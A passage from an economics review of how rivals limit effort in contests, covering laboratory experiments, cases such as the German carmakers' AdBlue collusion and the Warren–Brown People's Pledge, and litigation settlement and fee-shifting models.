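| Nobody | – | 58.1 |
| One member of each team, in three separate pairs | 25 | 59.7 |
| All six players together | 75 | 75.8 |
| Team-mates, who could also write to everyone | 75 to 100 | 81.3 |
| Team-mates only | 100 | 89.3 |

Talk among team-mates raised effort by more than half. When the other team could join the conversation, effort was 15 per cent lower than with talk among team-mates alone, but still well above the level without talk.

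Talk between opponents had no effect when team-mates couldn't talk, and the payoffs may explain why. Two opponents who both cut their effort from 62.5 to 25 would gain 14 points each, but their four team-mates would lose about 19 each. If all three pairs did the same, each player would lose about 23. Few players tried to make such a deal, and in these chats they most often complained about their team-mates.

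When players suggested a common effort level, their team agreed about 85 per cent of the time, and members broke only about a tenth of these agreements, mostly in the last round. Players trusted the other team less than their own. Even when everyone read every message, 31 per cent of choices were the maximum of 100. Players who could choose their audience wrote to the other team in only 46 per cent of rounds, often just to say hello, and some proposed lying to the other team. Effort averaged 70 when the two teams agreed on a joint plan and 84 when they did not. Part of that gap may be because teams that already wanted to limit their effort were more likely to agree.

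A follow-up with teams of two is a better test of collusion on low effort, because the four players together would have done best at an effort of 29, below the equilibrium of 42.6. Average effort was 44.0 when everyone could talk and 46.8 when nobody could, and the difference appeared only in the first half of the game. Talking could help the two teams agree on low effort, but it also helped each team get its own members to put in more.

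*Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* reports similar opposing effects in a contest where a group's strength depends on the member who puts in the least effort. Talk within groups made them compete more aggressively and lowered earnings, while talk between groups made the competition less destructive. In the Innsbruck experiment, talk within groups raised earnings because effort also produced income.

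### Paying a rival to stay out

In theory, two contestants can avoid conflict if one pays the other to withdraw and both are bound by the deal. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, tested this in a two-player lottery contest for a prize of 60, where each player's equilibrium effort was 15. The 104 students played 30 rounds, each against a randomly drawn rival.

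In two of the three conditions, one player could offer the other a payment before the contest. In the binding condition, a player who accepted the payment gave up the contest, and the player who offered it took the prize. In the non-binding condition, a player could accept the payment and still compete. Selfish players should offer 15 in the binding condition, which is what the recipient would expect to earn by competing, and nothing in the non-binding condition.

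| | No payments | Non-binding payments | Binding payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Contests avoided | 0% | 14% | 68% |
| Effort per player when they fought | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| Effort per player over all rounds | 29.3 | 20.7 | 8.6 |
| Pair's joint earnings, out of 60 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |

Without payments, the players spent almost the whole prize fighting over it. Binding payments cut average effort by 71 per cent, to well below the contest's equilibrium of 15. Almost all of the reduction came from preventing contests, since players who did fight still spent far more than the equilibrium amount.

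Recipients accepted 67.5 per cent of binding offers. The offers they refused averaged 23.3, although players in this condition earned only about 3.5 on average when they fought. They accepted 17 per cent of offers up to 20, 69 per cent of those between 20 and 40, and all higher ones. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people refuse because they enjoy winning, and others because they resent an unequal division. People also often refuse small shares in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. Players who made low offers also tended to refuse more offers when they received them, so some may have preferred to fight.

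Payments reduced effort even when they were not binding. The player who could offer a payment did so in 68.5 per cent of rounds. Recipients accepted 327 of these 370 offers but still competed after at least three quarters of these acceptances. Offers between 20 and 40 prevented a contest only a third of the time. By these averages, a player who offered 25 spent about 24 on payments and gained about 18 from avoided contests, a net loss of about 6.

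Even when payments were non-binding, pairs earned much more than those without payments. Kimbrough and Sheremeta attribute 39 per cent of the gain to avoided contests and the rest to lower effort in the contests that took place. The second part is less certain, because the difference in effort between these contests and those without payments has a p-value of 0.07. If avoided contests are counted as zero spending, players with non-binding payments spent 30 per cent less than those without payments, but still 38 per cent more than the equilibrium amount.

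### Pairs who stop fighting

A truce is easier to recognise if it leaves each side with what it already has. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) uses a production-and-conflict game with this feature. Two players each start a round with an endowment of y and choose how much of it, c, to spend on fighting. The rest becomes their income. If both spend nothing, each keeps y. Otherwise a lottery contest decides the winner, who chooses how much of the loser's income to take.

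A winner who takes everything has 2y − cᵢ − cⱼ at the end of the round, and the loser has nothing. Player i therefore expects

cᵢ/(cᵢ + cⱼ) × (2y − cᵢ − cⱼ) = 2y·cᵢ/(cᵢ + cⱼ) − cᵢ,

which is also the expected payoff in a lottery contest for a prize of 2y. With an endowment of 60, the game therefore has the same equilibrium effort and the same critical discount factor as the two-player contest for 120. The difference is that if nobody spends anything, each player keeps 60 for certain instead of facing a draw for the whole 120.

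In the experiment, 206 people played ten rounds with the same partner and ten with strangers. Half played with the same partner first, and half with strangers first. Some played the game as described. Others played versions in which the loser could destroy their own income, either before or after learning how much the winner would take. The table gives spending on fighting as a percentage of the endowment. The equilibrium is 50 per cent.

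| | Loser cannot destroy income | Loser can destroy it before the winner decides | Loser can destroy it after the winner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 63.1 | 57.3 | 45.6 |
| Partners | 38.1 | 37.1 | 27.8 |
| Pairs with lasting peace | 13 of 38 | 10 of 32 | 14 of 33 |
| Spending in those pairs | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Spending in the other pairs | 54.5 | 51.0 | 44.0 |

Partners spent 35 to 40 per cent less than strangers, and less than the equilibrium amount in all three versions. In the lottery contests that Baik and colleagues ran with pairs, partners spent only about 8 per cent less than strangers, and more than the equilibrium amount.

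The average combines two very different groups of pairs. In 37 of the 103 pairs, neither player spent anything on fighting in at least five of the ten rounds. The other pairs spent nearly as much as strangers. In the version without destruction, the peaceful pairs earned about 94 per cent of their endowment, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Lacomba and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether they turned out peaceful, so these earnings don't show what an average pair would gain if it reached peace. The comparison between partners and strangers avoids this problem because the same people played in both conditions.

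Of the 37 pairs, 10 were peaceful from the first round. The other 27 fought first, and each became peaceful after a round in which one player spent nothing and the other spent something. The player who spent nothing was certain to lose that round and left their whole income for the winner to take. In the version without destruction, peace followed 24 per cent of such gestures made in the first five rounds. The rate was 44 per cent when the winner took relatively little and 6 per cent when the winner took more. These percentages come from 33 gestures in 20 pairs.

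Making the first move towards peace could still be worthwhile. Compared with the equilibrium payoff, it costs at most half an endowment once, and peace earns an extra half endowment in each later round. At a success rate of 24 per cent, the move raises expected earnings if at least five rounds remain. All the peaceful pairs in this version had stopped fighting by about the middle of the game, and they stayed at peace until the last round, when some players attacked.

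A winner's restraint made peace more likely only when it was clearly a sacrifice. When losers could destroy their income after learning what the winner would take, winners had a selfish reason to take less, and their restraint did not have this effect. Destroying income lowered spending on fighting among strangers by making victory less profitable, but it did not lead partners to make peace.

This game may have produced much more restraint than lottery contests do because peace in it is certain and visible. Lacomba and colleagues point out that Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith found little difference between partners and strangers in a 1998 experiment on a similar game in which complete peace was impossible. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so a direct test would change only what partners receive when nobody fights.

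### When victory lasts

Each round of that game started afresh, so a player who lost one fight could retaliate in the next. If victory instead removes the rival for good, a longer future can make fighting more attractive.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, ran an experiment with 72 students in California. In each round two players had 100 points to divide, and each had to pay 30 for arms. They decided once, at the start, whether to split the points or fight. If both chose to split, each earned 20 in every round. If either chose to fight, 30 of the 100 points were lost in the first round and a coin toss decided who got the rest. From then on the winner received all 100 points a round, the loser got nothing, and neither paid for arms.

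With a continuation probability of p, splitting is worth 20/(1 − p) to each player. Fighting is worth

½ × [70 + 100p/(1 − p)] − 30 = 5 + 50p/(1 − p).

Fighting is the better choice when p is above 1/3.

| Continuation probability | Value of splitting | Value of fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
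| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

People fought much more often when the game was likely to continue. Raising the probability of continuation from 0.5 to 0.75 made no significant further difference, although it greatly increased the advantage of fighting.

The result is compatible with the theory of collusion in repeated contests. A defeated player couldn't punish anyone, and nobody could disarm, so settling meant paying for arms in every round. Fighting was also less wasteful over a long game. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a pair that settled could expect to spend 240 points on arms, while a pair that fought lost only 90 in arms and destruction. The experiment measured how often people fought, and more fighting went with lower total costs. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on the same design, argues that cooperation is more likely if the destruction caused by fighting grows with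 the amount of arms.

Two firms that will compete for the same customers whatever happens are more like the players in Lacomba and colleagues' game. If one firm could bankrupt the other, McBride and Skaperdas's game is the better comparison, and more patient firms may then find a truce harder to reach.

### Cooperation followed by a contest for power

A contest can also undermine cooperation in another part of the same relationship. Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt*, studied political factions that compete in elections but have to work together to pass laws. In each round of their experiment, three players first decided whether to cooperate. A player who didn't cooperate got 60. If all three cooperated, each got 110 when they had equal power, and more powerful players got a larger share when power was unequal. The players then competed for power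 in the next round. Each player's new share of power depended on their spending multiplied by the power they already had. There was a 7/8 chance of another round.

A small lead can grow quickly under this rule. Suppose three players start with equal power, and one spends 20 in each contest while the others spend 10. The bigger spender's share of power rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds, 80 per cent and 89 per cent. After the fourth contest, each of the other two would earn only about 51 by cooperating, less than the 60 they can get without cooperating. In an earlier experiment by Rosokha and colleagues, cooperation started at about 75 per cent and fell to about 15 per cent when past power gave players this kind of advantage. Deck and colleagues also saw spending rise when winners carried over part of their effort to the next round.

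A spending limit slows this process because the leader can't outspend the others by much. In theory, full cooperation is stable with a limit of 10 but not with a limit of 50. In the experiment, limits raised cooperation from 37 to 73 per cent of decisions, and from 15 to 60 per cent in the eighth and later rounds. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the sessions without a limit took place a year earlier.

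In another condition, the players voted on the limit themselves. Most learned to agree on a low limit, and those who did cooperated more and earned more. The experimenter's software enforced whatever limit they chose, an advantage that contestants often lack. Many people will apparently accept a cap on their own spending when it also applies to their rivals.

### How much each condition lowered effort

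The table compares average effort with a control condition and, where possible, with the one-shot equilibrium. Contests that players avoided count as zero effort.

| Condition | Game | Compared with control | Compared with equilibrium | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail between two rivals | Highest effort wins | About 75% lower than without talk | Unknown | One experiment |
| Talk across teams as well as within them | Team tournament | 15% lower than with talk within teams only | 21% higher | One experiment; another agrees on the direction |
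| Binding payments | Lottery contest | 71% lower than without payments | 43% lower | One experiment |
| Non-binding payments | Lottery contest | 30% lower than without payments | 38% higher | One experiment |
| Same partner each round, with peace possible | Production and conflict | 35–40% lower than among strangers | 24–44% lower | Three versions in one study |

McBride and Skaperdas fixed the cost of arms, and Rosokha and colleagues imposed a cap on spending, so their experiments don't give comparable figures for voluntary restraint. Most of the other estimates each come from a single experiment with students, and repeating it could change the size of the effect considerably.

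Binding payments and the chance of complete peace both brought average effort below the equilibrium level, and both let players secure a known sum without fighting.

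## Observed agreements among firms, workers and candidates

Rivals outside the laboratory rarely have someone who, like an experimenter, can guarantee a payment or enforce a truce. In the best-documented cases, they limited something each side could check, such as the size of a tank or television advertising, and mostly did not limit their total effort.

### Research races as contests

Research seems a likely place for collusion, because a few firms often pursue the same discovery and much of what the losers spend produces nothing. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) gives conditions under which this rivalry is the same game as a Tullock contest.

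In one kind of innovation contest, firms pay for experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random quality, and the best idea wins a fixed prize. Every experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 20 of the 30 experiments has a two-thirds chance of winning, as it would in a lottery contest where each experiment was a ticket.

The first firm to make the discovery wins a patent race. Suppose each firm pays for a laboratory at the start, and a laboratory that costs twice as much is twice as likely to make the discovery on any given day. A firm's chance of winning is then its share of total spending. If firms don't mind waiting for the prize, the race is a lottery contest. If the daily chance of discovery is instead proportional to spending raised to the power r, it is a Tullock contest with exponent r. But when firms pay for research until one of them succeeds,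 their costs depend on how long the race lasts, and the ordinary contest formula no longer fits.

Firms that do mind waiting would collude in a different way. A firm that spends x against rivals who spend X then expects

V·x/(x + X + k) − x,

where k is the discount rate divided by the yearly rate of discovery that one unit of spending buys. Suppose a patent is worth 120 million, each million spent adds one percentage point to the yearly rate of discovery, and firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year, so that k is 5. Two competing firms spend about 30 million each, expect a profit of 25.5 million each and make the discovery after 1.7 years on average. To maximise their joint profit, they would spend only 9.7 million each. Each would then expect 38 million, but the discovery would take 5.1 years. They would not cut spending to zero, because then there would be no patent to share. Collusion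 in a race slows research down without stopping it, and in this example everyone who could use the discovery waits three times as long.

### A prize that ends the race

Once a patent ends a race, rivals can punish a broken agreement only in later contests. Suppose two equal firms play a lottery contest for a large prize W, then compete in every later period for a smaller prize V, with a discount factor of 0.9. A firm that breaks an agreement to spend nothing on the large prize gains W/2. If its rival responds by never cooperating again (a grim trigger), the firm loses V/4 in each later period, which has a present value of 2.25V. The agreement therefore holds only if W is at most 4.5 times V. If there are no later contests, nothing deters a breach. The winner may also drive its rival out of the market. In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, where winners could likewise eliminate their opponents,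 a longer future made people fight more.

*Publish or Perish*, an article on patent law, disputes the usual assumption in models of patent races that the loser disappears. A firm that is falling behind can publish its findings to stop its rival from getting a patent. It can therefore punish a rival for breaking an agreement to limit research before the race ends. But a firm that has kept its own laboratory small, as agreed, may have little to publish.

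Carmakers are better placed to collude on technology than firms competing for a single patent. They continually release new models and face a new emission standard every few years, so no single success ends their competition.

### German carmakers and cleaner exhaust

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which damage people's health. Carmakers can remove much of this gas by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires more frequent refills or a larger tank, which costs more and takes up boot space. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning beyond the legal minimum.

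According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary, the three companies agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would hold enough for 10,000 kilometres. They took this to mean 8 to 10 litres for most manufacturers. They knew that using more AdBlue could, in some real driving conditions, clean the exhaust better than the law required, and they signalled to each other that they would not aim to beat the standards in force.

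The companies monitored each other by exchanging details of their models' tank sizes, refill ranges and assumed AdBlue consumption. Any rival can measure a finished car's tank, but designers choose its size years earlier. By sharing information in advance, each company could learn of a rival's larger tank while it still had time to respond.

According to *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an initial agreement had failed, and an internal report then referred to an "urgent need for cooperation". In May 2014 Audi, part of the Volkswagen group, warned by email that the new European standard might require larger tanks. On 1 October 2014 the companies confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform size. The Commission treats that meeting as the end of the infringement, which had lasted five years and three months.

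The Commission learned of the contacts more than a year later, when Daimler reported them in December 2015 and so escaped a fine. Daimler, Volkswagen and BMW all settled. Volkswagen applied for leniency in July 2016 and received a 45 per cent reduction, and its fine after all reductions was €502 million. BMW did not apply for leniency and paid €373 million.

It is much less clear that the agreement reduced anyone's effort. The Commission found that the companies never introduced a uniform size and that their tanks stayed much larger than those they had discussed. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, Rebstock presented BMW's case that it had built tanks well above the agreed size, that the talks were not secret, and that they had no influence on its products. BMW had an obvious interest in saying so, but the official summary supports its claim about tank sizes.

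Tanks can exceed the agreed size and still be smaller than they would have been without an agreement. Alé-Chilet and colleagues find that tanks across the industry averaged about 16 litres in cars approved under the old laboratory test. Relative to a car's fuel consumption, the three companies' tanks were about 8 per cent smaller than other manufacturers'. In road tests, cars emitted three times the legal limit on average, and the economists estimate that a typical car would have needed a tank of nearly 30 litres to meet the limit.

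The agreement's share of this shortfall depends on what the companies would have done without it. In one set of estimates, the whole industry would have met the standard. In another, the industry would have broken the standard anyway, and the agreement only made the three companies' tanks even smaller. Across these scenarios, carmakers and buyers gained, but the extra pollution left society worse off by between €1.6 billion and €5.6 billion.

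The incentives also differ from those in a Tullock contest. In the model of Alé-Chilet and colleagues, a carmaker that fits a larger tank loses customers to its rivals, because buyers want boot space. It would break the agreement only because a cleaner car lowers the penalties it can expect for exceeding the limit. The companies gain by holding back together because a regulator is less likely to single out one offender among several, and none of them has much reason to report the others. They could also have punished a defector by excluding it from future joint research, though nobody has shown that they did. The Commission thought the companies could have competed for customers on cleaner exhaust, which is closer to a contest but still has no fixed prize.

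The Commission did not object to everything the engineers had discussed. In a letter to the companies (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), its competition department saw no reason to pursue their common design for the AdBlue filler neck or their joint work on dosing software. It also accepted a common position on future legislation, provided that they did not use it to coordinate their behaviour in the market. Competitors thus have more freedom to save money by lobbying together than by agreeing to innovate less.

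### The American smog-control case

Half a century earlier, in January 1969, the US government brought a similar case against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to eliminate competition in equipment that reduces pollution from cars. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which 14 other states joined, describes the alleged agreement in more detail. Its contents are allegations, and the companies settled the government's case without a trial.

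The states alleged that the carmakers had agreed as early as 1953 not to compete on pollution control, to fit new equipment only on a common date, and to restrict publicity about their research. They also alleged that in 1961 the carmakers delayed fitting a device for crankcase fumes outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some were willing to. Compliance with a common date is easy to check because companies can inspect their rivals' new cars.

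The companies also shared patents under a 1955 agreement. If every member can use a discovery, the one that makes it gains little advantage over the others and has little reason to outspend them. Because patent sharing reduces the prize for winning and doesn't rely on punishing members who try to win, it can discourage a research race even when nobody can see what rivals spend. Hidden spending undermines most other agreements on low effort.

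Outside inventors threatened this arrangement. The states alleged that the companies assessed outsiders' patents jointly and insisted that anyone who licensed a patent to one company offer the others equally good terms. According to Time's *Autos*, the Justice Department claimed that the carmakers finally fitted pollution devices only because companies outside the industry had developed similar ones. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler argued that the charges would inhibit joint work on pollution.

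A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The government and the companies then negotiated for eight months over a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. Several local governments wanted the companies to admit liability, which would have helped those governments claim damages, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The court entered the decree on 29 October 1969.

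The surviving text of the restrictions, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the companies from conspiring to limit the development of pollution equipment, agreeing to delay fitting it, or agreeing not to make individual statements to regulators. They had to give anyone who asked a license, normally royalty-free, to the patents they had shared before the decree. Genuine joint research remained legal. The government and the companies had earlier tried to let the decree lapse, but according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the court withdrew its approval in 1981 because they had not followed the required procedure. The modified version was due to expire in November 1987.

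Both judgments rest on the parties' consent, without any finding of fact. The documents also do not compare research spending with and without an agreement. If the allegations are true, the one-year delay to the crankcase device is the clearest measure of lost effort.

### Fruit pickers paid relative to one another

An employer that records each worker's output can measure how much people hold back far better than a competition authority can. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) used such records to compare fruit pickers under two pay schemes. Under relative pay, pickers earned more if they picked more relative to their co-workers' average. Under piece rates, pay depended only on a picker's own output, so working faster didn't reduce anyone else's pay.

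The average picker was at least 50 per cent more productive under piece rates than under relative pay.

Relative pay resembles a proportional-prize contest because pickers who all slow down equally earn the same for less work. A selfish picker in a large group would still have almost as much reason to work hard as under piece rates. With 40 equally fast pickers and pay per kilo otherwise the same, an extra kilo earns only a fortieth less than under piece rates, because it slightly raises the group's average.

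Unlike in the usual Tullock contest, no single picker wins the prize, and effort is physical work rather than money. Picking gets more tiring the faster one works, whereas a lobbyist's hundredth dollar costs the same as the first. The effort also produces fruit for the employer to sell. Since nobody can directly observe how tiring the work is, the one-shot equilibrium is much harder to calculate than in a laboratory experiment.

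Bandiera and colleagues conclude that pickers under relative pay partly took into account the harm their effort did to others, especially when working alongside friends. Under piece rates, friendships made no difference to productivity. This helps rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that friends slowed each other down by chatting, because they would have chatted under piece rates too. It also suggests that effort under relative pay fell below the level selfish workers would choose, not just below its level under another pay scheme.

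Pickers held back only when they and their co-workers could monitor each other. Bandiera and colleagues therefore rule out pure altruism as the motive, since it would have led pickers to hold back even when unobserved. Fear of retaliation fits better. In the Nottingham laboratory experiments, where players were anonymous and had no friendships at stake, those who could see their rivals' spending still spent more than the equilibrium amount.

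### The People's Pledge

In early 2012 the Republican senator Scott Brown and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, rivals for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, tried to control the effort that outside groups were making on their behalf. These groups had spent millions of dollars on attack advertisements in the state. The candidates' staffs met to discuss a truce but failed to agree. According to WBUR's *Brown, Warren Reach Deal On Third-Party Ads* (2012), Warren then sent Brown a revised agreement that she said closed the loopholes in his proposal, and he signed it within minutes.

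Warren and Brown agreed that if an outside group ran an advertisement that helped one of them, that candidate had to give half the advertisement's cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. Fandos, in *Warren, Brown Sign Pledge to Regulate Third-Party Advertisements*, reported that the candidate had three days to pay and that the two campaigns were responsible for monitoring. The candidates also wrote jointly to the outside groups and to broadcasters. Blue Mass Group's *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012) includes the letter to broadcasters.

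Even with the penalty, a candidate could gain from outside advertising. Suppose a group spent $100,000 on an advertisement for Brown, and his campaign had to give $50,000 to charity. If the advertisement helped him as much as $100,000 of his own advertising would have, he was still $50,000 better off. The penalty made him worse off only if a dollar of outside spending was worth less than 50 cents of his own.

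Outside advertising nevertheless stopped abruptly, as GBH's *Warren-Brown Pledge Keeps Attack Ads at Bay* (2012) describes. By late March it had nearly disappeared, and Brown had paid or agreed to pay the penalty twice, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). Publicity was probably a major reason. Both candidates had told voters that they didn't want outsiders' help, so a group that ignored them risked embarrassing the candidate it supported.

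An election has a known last day, so an agreement that relied on future retaliation should have fallen apart as that day approached. The People's Pledge did not depend on a later election for enforcement, because each advertisement was visible at once and carried its own penalty, and voters would judge both candidates in November. GBH's *Markey Calls for People's Pledge, Gomez Balks* (2013) reported a Common Cause Massachusetts study that found the pledge had held and had significantly reduced outside money. Common Cause campaigns against the influence of money in politics, so it was not a neutral judge, but press reports during the campaign support the same conclusion.

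Less outside advertising doesn't prove that total effort fell. The pledge didn't limit the candidates' own spending, and supporters who would have given to an outside group could give to a campaign instead. Outside groups could also look for methods the pledge didn't clearly cover. In September 2012, readers of Blue Mass Group's *Is a Crossroads robocall within the agreement* (2012) argued over whether a conservative group's automated phone calls broke the pledge.

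Brown lost the election. Hartman and Moody (2012), in *Outside money ban in Massachusetts Senate race is working*, reported that consultants were already asking in July whether the ban had hurt him electorally. In the state's next Senate race, in 2013, the Democrat Edward Markey proposed a similar pledge, and his Republican opponent, Gabriel Gomez, declined. A candidate who expects more help from outside groups than the opponent gets has good reason to refuse, just as the stronger side in an unequal contest does better by competing than by accepting even odds.

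Brown and Warren's success also made the pledge useful as a campaign tactic. According to WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014), later demands often seemed meant as much to attack an opponent as to limit outside money. A candidate who expects a refusal can safely propose a pledge and then criticise the opponent for preferring outside money. Such proposals are therefore weak evidence that either side wanted a truce.

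### Which agreements become known

Rivals who collude successfully in secret have good reason not to disclose it, and those who try and fail seldom write about it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such agreements succeed, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

Suppose that rivals attempt 200 agreements, of which 80 last and 120 soon collapse, so the true success rate is 40 per cent. Lasting agreements may be easier to discover because they leave more documents. If investigators find 20 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the failures, they will know of 16 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 73 per cent. But failures may be easier to discover if somebody leaves angry and talks. If investigators find 10 per cent of the failures and 5 per cent of the lasting agreements, they will know of 12 failures and 4 successes, a success rate of 25 per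 cent.

Law enforcement also affects which agreements become known. Alé-Chilet and colleagues note that authorities often prosecute collusion on prices but rarely collusion on technology, where the legal limits are less clear. The German carmakers kept records of their talks, perhaps because they didn't expect an investigation. Alé-Chilet and colleagues believe that Daimler and Volkswagen confessed because inquiries into Volkswagen's separate emissions scandal were likely to expose the agreement anyway. Without that scandal, the agreement might never have come to light. The companies' earlier failed attempt is known only because investigators looked into the later one. Authorities may now be paying more attention to agreements of this kind. In April 2025, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), from Britain's Competition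 and Markets Authority, dealt with restraint in another area where carmakers could have competed on environmental performance.

This problem affects the study of fruit pickers less, because Bandiera and colleagues measured everyone's output and did not start from a known conspiracy. But they studied a single workplace, where the employer used both pay schemes. An employer whose workers compete hard under relative pay has less reason to try another scheme, so workplaces that allow this comparison may be ones where workers held back more than usual.

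Failed proposals are easier to observe for campaign pledges than for the other agreements, because candidates usually propose pledges in public. In July 2014, WBUR named one race that year in which candidates had signed a pledge, the Democratic primary for governor of Rhode Island, and five others in which someone had proposed one. The list leaves out candidates who approached an opponent privately and then dropped the idea.

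## Evidence from litigation

Unlike most of the rivals in the previous section, the two sides in a lawsuit can sign an agreement to stop competing and have a court enforce it. Most eventually settle this way, but they find it much harder to keep their effort low while the case is still running.

### Settlement as enforceable low effort

Suppose a plaintiff sues for $120,000, both sides have equally good cases, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total legal spending. Both sides compete for the same $120,000, which the plaintiff wants to gain and the defendant wants to keep. In equilibrium, each spends $30,000. The plaintiff expects to receive $60,000 and have $30,000 left after paying lawyers. The defendant expects to lose $90,000, of which $60,000 goes to the plaintiff and $30,000 to lawyers.

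Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between $30,000 and $90,000 to a trial. The range is $60,000 wide, which is the total they would otherwise spend on litigation. If they settle for $60,000 before spending anything, each gets the payoff of full collusion. Neither can then gain by secretly hiring more lawyers, because the plaintiff has given up the claim, which ends the contest.

In New York, lawyers who work for a share of the winnings must report how much their clients recovered. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, analysed these reports for 2004 to 2013 and found that 84 per cent of cases settled. The average recovery was almost exactly the same in settled and litigated cases, as one would expect if the parties settled near the middle of the range. This evidence is only suggestive, because cases that settle may differ from cases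 that don't.

A high settlement rate also doesn't prove that litigants spend little. Suppose each side in the example has already spent $20,000 of its $30,000. Settling now saves each side only the remaining $10,000, so the range shrinks to between $50,000 and $70,000. A pair that settles on the morning of the trial counts as a success in the statistics, even though it has wasted nearly as much as a pair that went to court.

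### Why the parties don't settle at once

Optimism can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. If each side thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and plans to spend $30,000, the plaintiff won't accept less than $60,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $60,000. If they are slightly more optimistic, the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum.

Even realistic parties may have to spend money before they settle. In *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, Hubbard (2018) shows that a fully informed defendant may do best by stalling until the plaintiff pays to file a suit, and then settling. McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2014) find, in a model supported by an experiment, that a trial can also be worth its cost when the ruling strengthens property rights and so deters expensive lawsuits later.

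Some plaintiffs want to hurt the defendant as well as collect money. Guha and Lavie (2025), in *Private Information in Two-Dimensions*, study bargaining in which plaintiffs privately know both their damages and their motives. In the example, a plaintiff who values each dollar the defendant loses at 50 cents would need at least $50,000 to settle, instead of $30,000, even if trial spending stayed the same. A defendant who thinks this plaintiff only wants money may offer $40,000 and end up in court.

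### Escalation inside a live case

Much of the spending before trial goes on discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A discovery request can cost far more to answer than to write, so litigants have a reason to spend that the basic contest model leaves out, which is to impose costs on the other side.

Suppose the plaintiff sends a request that costs $2,000 to write and $20,000 for the defendant to answer, and that the answer won't change the odds at trial. The most the defendant would pay to settle rises from $90,000 to $110,000. If the two sides settle halfway between that and the least the plaintiff would accept, the settlement rises from $60,000 to $70,000, so the plaintiff spends $2,000 to gain $10,000. The defendant can send a similar request and bring the settlement back to $60,000. Each side has then wasted $2,000 if they settle immediately,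 or $22,000 if they answer the requests first.

The two sides could agree in advance not to raise their spending just before the trial, but as in other contests with a known end, neither can easily make that promise credible. A settlement avoids the problem by ending the contest, whereas an agreement to limit spending during the case has to hold through every later request and motion.

### When the loser pays

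In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. Under the rule common in England and much of Europe, the loser pays most of the winner's costs too. Suppose the loser pays all of both sides' costs. A litigant who spends x against a rival who spends y, and wins with probability p, then expects

pV − (1 − p)(x + y).

In the lottery contest, 1 − p equals y/(x + y), so the expected bill is just y, and the payoff becomes

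pV − y.

A litigant's expected cost does not depend on its own spending. An extra dollar increases the loser's bill but makes the litigant less likely to pay it, and the two effects cancel. Since the dollar still raises the chance of winning V, both sides always want to spend more, so no finite amount of spending is an equilibrium.

This extreme result depends on the exponent r. When both sides spend x, one more dollar raises a litigant's chance of winning by r/(4x), and winning is worth the claim plus both sides' costs. The litigant has to pay for that dollar only after losing, which happens half the time. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

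r(V + 2x)/(4x) = 1/2, so x = rV/(2(1 − r)).

The formula holds only when r is below 1. When r is 1 or above, spending is again unlimited. The table shows the formula's results for the $120,000 claim.

| Exponent r | Spending per side if each pays its own costs | Spending per side if the loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| 0.5 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.75 | $22,500 | $180,000 |
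| 1 | $30,000 | no limit |

When r is above 0.5, both sides would do better to avoid this trial, the plaintiff by not suing and the defendant by paying the claim. Farmer and Pecorino (1999), in *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, model these decisions and the merits of the case. They find that whether fee-shifting is desirable depends heavily on the legal technology parameter, which describes how spending affects the verdict. In the table, the loser-pays rule multiplies spending by 2/(1 − r), which rises from about 2.7 at r = 0.25 to 8 at r = 0.75.

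The unlimited escalation at r = 1 depends on the two sides having equally strong cases. Suppose r is still 1, but the plaintiff would win three times in four if both sides spent the same amount. Once the plaintiff spends more than $60,000, each dollar the defendant adds raises the defendant's expected loss, so an equilibrium exists in which the defendant stops fighting.

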